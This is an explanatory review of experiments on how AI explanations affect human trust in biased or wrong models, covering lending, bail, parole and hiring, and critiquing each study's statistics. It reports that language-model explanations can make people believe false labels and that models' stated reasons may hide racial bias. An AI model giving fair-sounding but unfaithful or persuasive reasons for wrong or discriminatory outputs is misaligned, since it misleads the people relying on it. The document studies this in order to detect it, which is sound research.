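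*Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured 11 kinds of bias in the reasoning and answers of five models. In most cases, the correlation between bias in the reasoning and bias in the answers was below 0.6, so the first accounted for less than 36% of the variation in the second.

Newer models than the ones in these studies may behave differently, and their users may see less of the reasoning. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) says that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show a summary of the reasoning instead of the full text. The summary might leave out race even if the model mentioned it in the full text.

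### Good reasons for wrong answers

Most experiments with readers have tested a different problem, in which a language model argues for a false answer. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked 589 Americans to rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI system then labeled each headline true or false, sometimes wrongly, and participants could revise their rating. Some participants saw only the label, while others also saw a GPT-3 explanation supporting it.

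| | False headline labeled true | True headline labeled false |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the wrong label alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Further effect of the explanation | +0.32 | −0.72 |

The explanations made people more likely to believe the wrong label, but about 70% of the total effect came from the label itself. The evidence for the explanations' share is weaker than the p-values (0.009 and 0.0001) suggest, because the analysis treated each person's 20 ratings as independent.

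Danry and colleagues also found that explanations of wrong labels changed people's beliefs more than explanations of correct ones. The wrong explanations aren't necessarily more convincing, because someone who already thinks a true headline is probably true can't become much more confident.

The researchers called an explanation logically valid when its claims, if true, would prove the label correct. People's belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when the explanation was invalid than when it was valid. This resistance to invalid arguments may not help much with hiring, where even honest reasons seldom prove that someone deserves an interview.

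People who scored higher on a test of careful thinking were not significantly better protected. People who trusted AI more were more swayed by wrong labels, but not significantly more by the explanations. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after reading an explanation that supported it. But they rated themselves after reading the explanation, which may have made them feel knowledgeable.

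Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, studied which kinds of writing work best. Their 205 participants each saw 40 exam-style questions with an AI's answer and a short explanation by another language model, Llama 3.3. Thirty of the answers were wrong. The explanations varied in four ways:

- reasoning, such as an analogy or a series of steps
- evidence, such as citations and statistics or an equation
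- style, which was neutral, flattering or sympathetic
- format, which was plain text or text with visual emphasis

Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7. Across all the reasons they gave for their trust, the average was 4.38 for wrong answers and 4.75 for correct ones, a modest but significant difference. The researchers emphasize a comparison in which trust was almost the same for wrong answers (4.53) and correct ones (4.59), but it includes only the 65% or so of cases in which participants said they had relied on the explanation. Someone who spotted a wrong answer would probably have credited their own knowledge instead, so their rating would have been excluded.

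The averages also hide large differences between questions.

| Questions | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| Medium | 4.79 | 4.88 |
| Hard | 4.72 | 4.52 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 4.68 | 4.76 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Politics and history | 3.82 | 4.92 |
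| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 |

People were much less willing to trust a wrong answer on easy questions, but on hard ones they trusted wrong answers slightly more than correct ones. This fits Sadeghi and colleagues' idea that explanations matter most when people can't check the answer themselves.

Fan and colleagues found that citations and statistics in a neutral tone tended to gain the most trust, while flattery and sympathy usually did worse. Their ranking of specific combinations is less reliable because each of the 126 possible combinations had an average of only about 49 ratings of wrong answers.

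They also conclude that younger and less educated people were the most vulnerable, but average trust in wrong answers was almost the same among people who had finished only high school (4.37) and those with doctoral or professional degrees (4.31). Trust in correct answers differed more, averaging 4.63 in the first group and 4.87 in the second. So the more educated participants were better at telling right from wrong answers, mainly because they trusted the right ones more. Trust in wrong answers varied unevenly with age. It was lowest among people aged 65 or over (3.92) and highest among those aged 55 to 64 (4.74).

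Nobody in this study saw a wrong answer without an explanation, so the study can't show how much trust the explanations added. Palod and colleagues compared wrong answers with and without explanations. They gave 125 high school graduates eight difficult science and mathematics problems, each with an AI's answer, and paid them for correctly judging whether the answer was right. Half the answers were wrong. The table below is calculated from the accuracy figures they report.

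| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues describe the full reasoning and the one-sided arguments as persuasive but not informative. Their results don't support this very well, because both kinds of explanation raised acceptance of correct answers by about 15 points and of wrong answers by only 2 to 5. With 25 people in each group, a difference of 5 points could easily be due to chance, and so could the apparent benefit of showing arguments on both sides.

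### Reasons that hide discrimination

Discrimination is harder to spot than a false answer. A participant might happen to know whether a headline is true, but whether to interview Todd Baker is a matter of judgment. Rejecting him could be reasonable, but here it is discriminatory because the model would have accepted him under another name.

No published experiment appears to have shown people a biased language model's own fair-sounding reasons and measured how far they trusted the model, but some come close. Palod and colleagues describe a study in which Sharma and colleagues showed people answers with either genuine or unfaithful explanations. When participants saw one answer at a time, they rated both kinds as equally trustworthy. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which 528 people screened résumés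 with simulated language models that preferred some races. Participants followed the recommendations up to 90% of the time, even when the bias was moderate, but this doesn't show what written reasons add to the recommendations. Correll and colleagues tested trust in a discriminatory model, but they assembled its explanations themselves.

The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run with Karvonen and Marks's résumés. One group of participants would see only the model's decisions, and a second would also see its reasons. Comparing these two groups would show whether the reasons raise trust. A third group would see each résumé under both names, with the model's decision and reasons for each, much as some law students saw the bail model's own rules.

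If people judge these reasons as the law students judged the bail explanations, most would accept the model, because the reasons mention experience and education but not race or gender. However, the group that saw both versions might not reject it as firmly as the law students did, because the bail rules explicitly treated African American defendants differently. A participant who saw Williams accepted and Baker rejected could assume the decision was close, and might need to see dozens of pairs before suspecting a bias of a few percentage points.

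## When does an explanation lower trust in a biased model?

Researchers originally hoped that explanations would lower people's trust in models that didn't deserve it, and in one early experiment they did. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method for explaining single predictions that needs only a model's outputs. LIME makes many altered copies of a case (for example, a photo with parts hidden), records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple linear model to those changes.

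### A classifier that looked for snow

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a bad classifier to see whether people would notice. They trained it on 20 photos in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photos, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise.

Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course looked at ten predictions from a classifier that labeled photos as huskies or wolves. Eight were right, and the two errors were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same photos with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions again.

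| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations clearly helped students notice the snow (p < 0.003). The evidence that they lowered trust is weaker. The p-value could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.09, depending on how many students changed their minds in each direction, which Ribeiro and colleagues don't report. Also, no group saw the photos twice without explanations, and some students may have become more suspicious just because someone asked them the same question again.

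LIME's results for photos also depend on how it hides parts of the image. If it replaces a patch of snow with the patch's average color, the patch becomes off-white and still looks like snow. For this reason, *LIMEtree* (2020) questions whether snow mattered as much as Ribeiro and colleagues suggested, but it seems to have tested a different classifier. The 60 extra photos are good evidence that the original classifier did rely on snow.

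In another of their experiments, explanations helped people pick the classifier that worked better on new data, even though it was less accurate on the original data. Two classifiers sorted online posts into Christian and atheist ones. The first scored 94.0% on posts from its original source but only 57.3% on new web pages, because it relied on clues such as authors' names. The second, trained without many of those clues, scored 88.6% and 69.0%. Online workers who compared the words each classifier relied on were good at choosing the second.

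In both experiments, the explanation contained evidence against the model that readers could recognize without special knowledge, such as knowing that snow doesn't distinguish a wolf from a husky. The law students read an explanation that made the bail model look good and contained no such evidence.

### People who understood a biased model trusted it less

Kaufman and colleagues studied explanations that always listed the prohibited feature but differed in how clearly they showed its effect. They trained a loan model on census data, using age, education, occupation, weekly working hours and sex. On a test set, the model approved 24% of the men and 1.4% of the women.

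About three-quarters of the 818 participants had at most a beginner's knowledge of machine learning. Each participant saw charts for three men, three women, and a man and a woman who differed only in sex but received different decisions. Few people outside an experiment would see such a revealing pair.

In the first part of the study, 438 people each saw one of six kinds of chart. LIME, ELI5 and two versions of SHAP show the size and direction of each feature's effect with bars, colors or numbers. Anchors gives an if-then rule under which the model would keep making the same prediction. Ceteris-Paribus charts graph each feature separately to show how the output would change if only that feature changed. Readers have to work out a feature's importance from how much its graph varies.

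The researchers measured comprehension with questions such as which feature mattered most to a decision, and perceived bias with questions such as whether the model was fair. They measured trust with five ratings for each case. The table shows the average totals.

| Chart | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
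| SHAP force | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-Paribus | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

The two kinds of chart that people understood least also led to the least perceived bias and the most trust. Across individuals, the correlation between comprehension and trust was −0.28, so differences in comprehension account for only about 8% of the variation in trust.

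Kaufman and colleagues then used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two things runs through a third. Here, the possible link was that people who understood the charts noticed more bias, and that people who noticed more bias trusted the model less. The analysis estimates each step and multiplies them:

- One more point of comprehension went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias.
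- One more point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust.
- The indirect effect is therefore 0.27 × (−2.35) = −0.63 points of trust for each point of comprehension.

Someone who scored ten points higher on comprehension would be expected to report about six points less trust, through their view of the model's bias. The remaining direct effect of comprehension on trust was +0.05 and not statistically significant, so people with the same view of the model's bias trusted it about equally, however well they understood the chart.

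These figures don't prove that understanding caused distrust. Careful people may be both better at reading charts and more suspicious of loan models. Participants also answered the questions about bias and trust together, so someone who disliked the model could have rated it poorly on both. The researchers therefore ran three controlled experiments.

### Changing the model and changing the chart

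Each experiment compared two groups of about 75 people. The table gives the results as Cohen's d, the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation.

| What changed | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit values added to Ceteris-Paribus charts | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Fairer model, same chart design | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Same biased model, busier chart | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

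In the first experiment, making the charts easier to understand increased perceived bias and lowered trust, as the mediation analysis would predict.

For the second, the researchers trained a new model to approve similar shares of men and women, and of older and younger people. It was 79.0% accurate, compared with 81.4% for the biased model. Trust rose by 0.44 standard deviations. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who saw the fairer model would report more trust about 62% of the time.

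The bail study lacked this comparison. The loan results suggest that people can tell a fairer model from a biased one when the chart is clear, but not very reliably. Some participants thought even the fairer model was discriminatory because sex and age were among its inputs. Like the law students, they seem to have checked which features were present instead of how much they mattered.

In the third experiment, everyone saw explanations of the same biased model, but one group's charts showed extra Ceteris-Paribus graphs when people moved the mouse over a feature, while the other group's charts had no axes. The group with the extra graphs perceived less bias and trusted the model more, even though the two groups understood it almost equally well. This result is more worrying because it means the supplier of an explanation could gain trust without hiding or misstating anything, much as Correll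 and colleagues did with accurate but irrelevant details about their bar-exam model.

The reported p-value (below 0.001) overstates the evidence for this last effect. With 75 people in each group, chance alone would produce a difference of 0.20 standard deviations or more about one time in five. The researchers seem to have counted each person's seven sets of answers as independent, which makes the sample look much larger than it was. The effect of the fairer model on trust would still be significant if each person were counted only once.

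Trust also depended strongly on how people expected the model to treat them. Participants trusted the model much more if they thought it would give them a loan, or would be right to refuse them one (d = 1.26). They also perceived less bias in it (d = −0.98). This may be partly because people who already trust a model expect it to treat them well. But the difference in trust is nearly three times as large as the effect of making the model fairer.

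### Letting people ask about race

A reader who suspects bias could ask about it directly if the explanation were interactive. *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, 2017) describes a method that lets users choose which parts of the data they want explained. MUSE, the tool used in the bail study, can do this too. If a judge asks how the model treats defendants of different races, MUSE returns rules that divide defendants by race and then show the predictions within each group.

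Lakkaraju and Bastani gave this version to the six law students who hadn't taken part in the main experiment. One of the six (16.7%) said they would trust the bail model enough to deploy it, close to the 9.1% who trusted it after seeing the model's own rules and far below the 88% who trusted it after reading the flattering explanation.

With only six people, the 95% confidence interval for the share who would trust the model runs from 0.4% to 64%, so the result is compatible with almost no one or most people trusting it. Still, interactive and flattering explanations are unlikely to have the same effect. If the flattering explanation convinced eight of nine students, as the percentages suggest, Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.01 for the difference. But that test assumes random assignment, and Lakkaraju and Bastani don't say how they chose the six.

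The result also doesn't show that being able to ask questions helped. Only 10% of students trusted the model after reading an ordinary explanation that included race and gender, so the interactive tool may have lowered trust just by displaying the same facts. The earlier survey about features may also have prompted the students who used the tool to look for race. Lakkaraju and Bastani don't report what the six asked, or whether the one who trusted the model asked about race.

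Asking for rules by race can also make a model seem to use race when it doesn't. Suppose the lender from the earlier example actually decided by zip code and ignored group. It would approve 48 of the 50 people in group A, who live mostly in the north, and only 3 of the 50 in group B. If someone asked how it treated the two groups, the shortest answer would be "approve group A and refuse group B," with a fidelity of 95%. The reader would wrongly conclude that the model used group.

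A better question is whether any decision changes when only the applicant's group changes. *Explainability Requires Interactivity* (2021) proposes a similar approach for image classifiers. Users guess what a model responds to, edit a picture to test their guess, and see whether the prediction changes. Lakkaraju and Bastani also suggest that explanations should capture what causes a model's predictions, but they didn't test such explanations on people.

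### Showing people the results for each group

People can also judge a model by its results for different groups, without knowing which features it uses. In *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?* (Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues, 2023), 1,326 people chose repeatedly between two investment models after seeing each model's past returns for men and for women. One model gave both groups the same return, such as 50%. The other gave unequal returns but had a higher average, such as 40% for men and 80% for women.

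The table shows how often people chose the fair model.

| | Biased model favored their gender | Biased model favored the other gender |
|---|---|---|
| Men investing for themselves | 17.3% | 49.6% |
| Women investing for themselves | 26.1% | 68.5% |
| Men investing for a client | 35.0% | 41.7% |
| Women investing for a client | 41.6% | 58.4% |

Most people chose the biased model when it favored them, even though they could see the unequal returns. They were less selfish when investing for a client whose gender they didn't know, but many still chose the model with the higher average return.

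Gaba and colleagues treat the choice of investment as a measure of trust, but it also reflects what people think will make money, and the biased model was often more profitable to choose. The experiment therefore shows that people may use a model they can see is biased, not that they think it is fair. This matters if the person choosing a hiring or lending model isn't in the group it harms.

An explicit warning had a stronger effect. In a later experiment, people were less likely to choose a model labeled as biased, even when it was the fairer of the two. A label can therefore drive people away from a model whether or not the label is accurate.

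The format of the figures had a less consistent effect. People chose the fair model 49.8% of the time when they read the returns as text and 34.8% when they saw bar charts. But in a second experiment, with 410 people and more versions of each format, the shares were 41.0% for text and 42.7% for charts.

### Parole decisions with a display of bias

In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues showed people a display of a model's supposed ethnic bias while they made parole decisions. Unlike investors choosing between models, these participants had to make decisions about individual people. They were 48 American non-experts, half of them Black and half White, and half of each group were women.

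The cases came from the COMPAS data. The researchers copied each criminal history and assigned it equally to Black and White men and women, to separate it from race and sex. Participants made eight decisions alone, 16 with an AI's recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and the bias display. The order of the three conditions varied. In the display, a line marked the direction and size of the AI's overall bias, and bars showed how much each feature contributed to it.

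The researchers calculated how much each participant's results differed between groups, ignoring the direction. The table gives the average differences in percentage points.

| Gap between groups | Alone | With AI | With AI and bias display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, by race | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Accuracy, by sex | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Share refused parole, by race | 27.1 | 18.8 | 14.4 |
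| Share refused parole, by sex | 22.9 | 18.8 | 11.7 |

All four gaps differed significantly across the conditions, and Daish and colleagues conclude that the displays made decisions fairer. But the gaps would have shrunk even if the displays had no effect, because participants made more decisions in the later columns. When someone judges four Black and four White candidates, one decision changes the gap by 25 points, so luck alone will often produce a gap. With 16 candidates in each group, one decision changes it by about six points.

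Participants were right about 60% of the time in every condition. An unbiased person with that accuracy would, by chance, have an average accuracy gap of about 27 points after eight decisions, 19 after 16 and 14 after 32. The reported gaps are no larger. Daish and colleagues write that a simulation they ran beforehand showed that the different numbers of decisions didn't significantly affect the results, but this is hard to reconcile with these figures. A fairer comparison would use the same number of decisions in each condition.

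The displays did seem to improve one kind of decision, refusing parole. When participants decided alone, 45% of the candidates they refused had reoffended. That share was 53% with the AI and 63% with the bias display. The 45% is puzzling because half of all the candidates had reoffended, so people who were right 60% of the time overall should have been right about more than half of their refusals.

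The study also couldn't test whether people detect a biased model, because it didn't include one. The researchers balanced the recommendations across race, sex and the correct answer, so the AI was right half the time for every group. They generated the displays with random numbers and paired high-bias and low-bias displays equally with each kind of recommendation, so a participant who trusted the AI less after seeing a high-bias display was reacting to a number unrelated to the recommendation.

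It isn't clear that participants trusted the AI less, because the researchers didn't measure trust. Agreement with it fell only from 58.9% to 56.6%, which wasn't statistically significant. Participants correctly identified the amount of bias in a display 65% of the time and the group it harmed 60% of the time, so many may not have understood the displays well enough to use them.

### What worked, and what each remedy needs

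The best evidence is that trust falls when an explanation plainly shows a feature the model shouldn't use. This happened when students saw the snow, when loan charts showed the effect of sex more clearly, and when law students saw race and gender in the bail rules. The evidence for letting people ask questions comes from six students. Showing results by group makes unequal treatment visible, but the investment experiment suggests that people may accept it, and it is unclear from the parole experiment whether they would correct for it.

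All three remedies depend on information that the supplier of an explanation could withhold. Letting outsiders submit their own cases to the model and see the outputs would reduce that dependence.

| Remedy | What the supplier has to provide | What an outsider with access would still need |
|---|---|---|
| An explanation that shows the prohibited feature | A method that doesn't leave the feature out, and a clear chart | Realistic cases and the skill to choose a good method |
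| Questions about race or gender | A tool that gives accurate answers, and data that include race and gender | Someone who knows what to ask |
| Results by group | Decisions and group labels, plus true outcomes to calculate error rates | Group labels, and true outcomes to calculate error rates |

Access to the model would help most with the first two. LIME works from a model's outputs, so an outsider can produce an explanation without relying on the supplier's. They can also rerun the model with only a person's race changed, which would have exposed the bail model's bias no matter how fair the explanation made it look. But the supplier would have to give them the model it uses for real decisions, not a less biased copy.

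Access doesn't solve the problem of proxies. Someone still has to tell readers which colleges are associated with women, as in the loan study, and that requires gender data the lender may not have.

Comparing a model's results by group depends more on having records of them than on having access to the model. ProPublica's COMPAS data contain each defendant's risk score, race and later offenses, so anyone can compare the scores' errors by race without running the model. Daish and colleagues lacked access to COMPAS, so they could not show how much each feature contributed to its bias. They describe a method for doing this, which is to measure the gap between groups, shuffle one feature among the defendants, and measure the gap again. If shuffling the number of earlier crimes reduces the gap from 20 points to 5, that feature contributes 15 points.

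Even with full access, an auditor can't measure every kind of error. Records don't show whether defendants held in jail would have returned for trial if released, so an auditor can't observe how often a bail model was wrong about them.

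## Is trust a good measure of an explanation?

An obvious way to test whether a new method of explaining models is better than the old ones is to measure whether people trust the model more. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists 29 studies that measured trust, which it defines as "perceived confidence in a system's competence." It lists 23 that measured how well people did the task and only two that measured reliance.

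More trust is an improvement only if the model is trustworthy. In the bail study, the explanation that made the model look better than it was would rank first on trust.

### A ranking that picks the wrong method

Suppose a company is choosing between two charts for explaining lending models. The full chart lists every feature, and the short chart lists only the three that applicants most expect to see. The company tests both charts on a fair model and on one that lowers women's scores, showing each combination of chart and model to 100 people. All the numbers are invented.

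| | Trust the fair model | Trust the biased model | Average trust | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full chart | 70% | 20% | 45% | 50 points |
| Short chart | 80% | 75% | 77.5% | 5 points |

The short chart produces much higher average trust, but its readers can barely tell the fair model from the biased one. If refusing the fair model or accepting the biased one counts as a mistake, 95 of the 200 people who saw the short chart made one (20 + 75), when tossing a coin would produce about 100. Of the 200 people who saw the full chart, 50 made a mistake (30 + 20).

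Testing the charts on only one model wouldn't expose the problem, because people trust either model more when they see the short chart. If the company tested only the biased model and preferred the chart that gets less trust, it might choose a chart so confusing that people refuse every model.

The full chart also leads ten more people in every hundred to refuse the fair model, so it isn't always better. If one lending model in ten were biased, people would make mistakes 29% of the time with the full chart and 25.5% of the time with the short one. The full chart is better when more than about 15% of models are biased, or more than about 8% if accepting a biased model is twice as bad as refusing a fair one.

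Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, asked people to judge whether plates of food contained more than a certain percentage of fat, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. One kind of explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognized, and another showed four plates it had identified as similar. People preferred the ingredient lists and trusted them more, but they recognized the AI's errors better when they saw the similar plates.

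In a separate experiment, Buçinca and colleagues asked people only to predict what the AI would answer. This time people trusted the similar plates more, so the ranking by trust also depended on the task. A researcher who used trust to choose an explanation for the real task would have chosen the one that was worse for catching the AI's errors, though these were ordinary errors and not discrimination.

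### Warranted trust

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) calls trust warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. Its example is someone who trusts a model because it has an attractive interface. A well-funded team may build both a better interface and a better model, so the two often go together. But if the model got worse and the interface stayed the same, the person would trust it just as much, so the trust is unwarranted.

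They derive a test with three steps:

1. Measure how much people trust the model.
2. Make the model better or worse.
3. Measure trust again.

The more trust changes with the model, the more of it is warranted. In the invented example, replacing the fair model with the biased one reduces trust by 50 points with the full chart and by five with the short chart. Nearly all the people who accept the fair model after seeing the short chart would presumably have accepted the biased one too, so even their trust in the fair model is mostly unwarranted. It does them no harm here because the model happens to be fair.

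The test only works if researchers change the property they want to study. Jacovi and colleagues argue that people always trust a model to do something in particular, such as to be accurate or "to not discriminate based on race." If trust falls when researchers make a bail model less accurate, that doesn't show trust would also fall if the model started using race.

The size of the change also depends on how much worse the researchers make the model. A 20-point change might be a good result for a slight bias but a poor one for a blatant bias. The test is therefore more useful for comparing explanation methods on the same pair of models than for scoring a single method.

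Jacovi and colleagues also argue that trust exists only if the user has something to lose. The law students who answered the bail study's single question had nothing at stake, so by this definition they gave an opinion about the model without trusting it. Most of the experiments that used rating scales have the same limitation.

### Fewer complaints about a sexist decision

In *Some Critical and Ethical Perspectives on the Empirical Turn of AI Interpretability*, John-Mathews (2021) asked whether companies that test explanations on users will end up choosing ones that reveal less unfairness. In June 2020, 800 members of a consumer panel imagined that a bank's algorithm had refused them a loan of €1,500. Their profile in the scenario came from a real woman in a German credit dataset. The algorithm refused her but would have accepted her if she had been a man.

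Half of the participants read about an algorithm that used gender, and half about one that didn't. Each half had four groups of 100:

- One group got no explanation.
- One got a table of the points that the algorithm gave for each answer.
- One got a chart of Shapley values.
- One got a counterfactual explanation, which described changes that would have reversed the decision.

The counterfactual explanation was identical for both algorithms because it covered only things an applicant can change. According to the explanation, people would have got the loan if they had asked for less than 12 months to repay or, oddly, asked to borrow €3,000 to €4,000.

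The table shows average trust on a five-point scale and the share of people who wrote something critical about the decision.

| Explanation | Trust, gender used | Trust, gender not used | Critical comments, gender used | Critical comments, gender not used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points table | 3.7 | 3.7 | 51% | 35% |
| Shapley chart | 3.3 | 3.7 | 55% | 44% |
| Counterfactual | 3.7 | 3.6 | 38% | 39% |

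With the Shapley chart, people trusted the sexist algorithm significantly less than the other algorithm. With the points table, they criticized the sexist algorithm significantly more often but trusted both equally. With the counterfactual explanation, neither trust nor criticism differed significantly between the two.

Among people refused by the sexist algorithm, 55% of those who got no explanation wrote a critical comment, compared with 38% of those who got the counterfactual one (p = 0.016). John-Mathews concludes that a company that wants fewer complaints will choose the counterfactual explanation, which reveals the least about the discrimination. The company could do this without intending to hide anything.

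This is an inference about companies. The study doesn't show that people prefer explanations that reveal less, because nobody compared two explanations. The fall in criticism was also the only significant result among 12 comparisons with the group that got no explanation. If the explanations had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one result this strong would be about 18%.

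The points table may not have been a fair test either. In the version printed in the appendix, the woman refused by the sexist algorithm has a total of 201 points, below the 210 she needs. But the points listed for her answers add up to 243, so she should have got the loan. If participants saw this version, some may have criticized the arithmetic.

Unsurprisingly, people couldn't use identical text to tell the algorithms apart. The drop in criticism is more interesting, because everyone refused by the sexist algorithm had already read that gender was one of its inputs. The counterfactual explanation may have shifted their attention to the size and length of the loan. People may also complain less when someone tells them how to get what they want, which is a benefit. But a company that counted only complaints couldn't tell whether it had helped its customers or distracted them.

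### What the pooled studies show

*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between how explainable a system was and how much users trusted it. Explainability therefore accounts for only about 4% of the variation in trust. Atf and Lewis call the correlation "moderate" in their abstract but weak in the text, which seems more accurate.

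The studies' results also varied, and Atf and Lewis attribute 78% of that variation to real differences rather than chance. It isn't entirely clear which studies they included, because they say they excluded qualitative research but count 30 studies with qualitative measures of trust.

Even a precise average correlation wouldn't show whether explanations lead to warranted trust. The average would be 0.2 if the correlation were 0.2 for every model, or if it were 0.4 for good models and zero for an equal number of bad ones. The second result would be much better, but we'd need to know which models deserved trust to tell the two results apart.

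Reviews that count successes have the same problem. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found that explanations increased clinicians' trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments. In one of the other nine, trust fell because the explanations highlighted the wrong parts of the image. If the model really was using those parts, the clinicians were right to trust it less, even though the result counts as a failure when success means increased trust.

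The positive correlation may partly be a placebo effect, in which people treat any explanation as a sign of competence. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a position paper, cites an experiment that reached this conclusion and says it is false to assume that explanations guide people towards the right amount of trust. That seems too sweeping, since the students became more suspicious when they saw that a wolf classifier relied on snow. But the experiment is a good reason not to treat higher trust as evidence that people have understood the model.

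### The party that chooses the explanation

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that it matters whether the people who give and receive an explanation want the same thing. Developers debugging their own model want the most informative explanation they can get. But when a bank refuses someone a loan, the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the decision, so the bank has a reason to prefer an explanation that is hard to challenge, even if it reveals little about the model.

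The bank can also choose among explanations, because different methods can explain the same decision differently. Bordt and colleagues used four methods to explain one prediction about one person, made from 12 features by a model trained on census data. One version of SHAP gave a large share of the credit to the first feature, while a method called DiCE gave the most to the ninth. They argue that a complicated model usually has no single true reason for a decision, so the bank could choose the chart it liked and defend it as the output of a respectable method. It could also change the method's settings or its comparison data.

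People face similar incentives when they explain their own decisions, but Bordt and colleagues point out that we usually deal with the same people repeatedly. A doctor who gives bad reasons will eventually lose her patients' trust. Someone who applies to a bank once and gets one chart has no such history to judge it by and often no way to test it.

If companies also rank explanations by trust, a bank could mislead its customers without intending to. It can try several honest methods, keep the one customers trust most, and end up with one that makes its model's faults hard to see.

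Bordt and colleagues show that banks have the motive and the means to do this, but not how often they do it. A bank has reasons to avoid explanations that could be discredited in court, and it may want to find discrimination in its model before a regulator does. Many relationships also fall between the paper's two categories. A company that sells a bail model to a court would like to fix the model's faults, but would probably prefer that the court not find them before it signs the contract.

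### Why trust is still worth measuring

People don't benefit from a good model if they refuse to use it. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, say clinicians should trust AI enough to feel comfortable using it, but not so much that they follow it when it is wrong. In the invented example, 30% of the people who saw the full chart refused a fair model, and its designers should want to know why.

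Stated trust partly predicts behavior. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who rated their trust higher were more likely to follow the AI's advice. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), people with more trust were less likely to ignore correct advice, but also more likely to abandon their own correct answers when the advice was wrong. These effects offset each other, so trust predicted whether people would use the AI but not whether they would use it well.

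Some researchers prefer to measure reliance because they consider rating scales unreliable. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) measured reliance and found that one kind of counterfactual explanation increased it, as long as the explanation didn't hide key features. Ratings and behavior can differ. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), people who used an accurate classifier without explanations reported the most trust, but were harder to lure into a wrong answer than people who saw high-fidelity explanations.

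Ranking explanations by reliance instead of trust doesn't solve the problem, though. If the short chart leads people to follow the biased model's recommendations as often as the fair one's, it will rank first by reliance for the same reason it ranked first by trust.

The incentive argument is less worrying when developers are working on their own models, because many of them probably use explanations to find faults and have no interest in ones that make a model look good. But ranking explanations by trust is least useful to these developers, because they need explanations that make them trust a faulty model less.

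### What a better study would measure

A better study would test each explanation method on at least one good model and one bad one, assign people at random, and include groups that see no explanation. It would measure three outcomes.

| Outcome | What it would show | Why it isn't enough alone |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in each model | Whether people trust the good model more | People may prefer the good model for an irrelevant reason |
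| Detection of a planted fault | Whether people can say what is wrong | People may notice a fault and still follow the model |
| Decisions on individual cases | Whether the explanation helps people correct the model | People may decide well by ignoring the model altogether |

A study that tests whether people can detect bias also needs a fair model for comparison, because someone who calls every model biased will find every planted fault. If 80% of people say the biased model uses gender and 60% say the same of the fair model, most of the correct answers about the biased model come from general suspicion.

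Researchers should also plant more than one kind of fault. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) tested four styles of explanation on more than 160 crowdworkers. They found that some styles may be better for exposing unfairness across a whole model, while others suit unfairness in particular cases. They also found that people considered certain explanations inherently less fair. Such a style could seem good at exposing bias if researchers tested it only on biased models.

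If the true gaps in trust were 50 and 5 points, as in the invented example, such a study would need about 110 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that one chart separated the models better. If the short chart's gap were 30 points because only half of its readers trusted the biased model, the study would need about 610 people for the same chance.

Several experiments already include a fairer model for comparison.

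| Study | Fairer model | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Kaufman and colleagues | Approved similar shares of men and women | Trust, perceived bias and comprehension |
| John-Mathews | Did not use gender | Trust, perceived fairness, critical comments and wish to contest |
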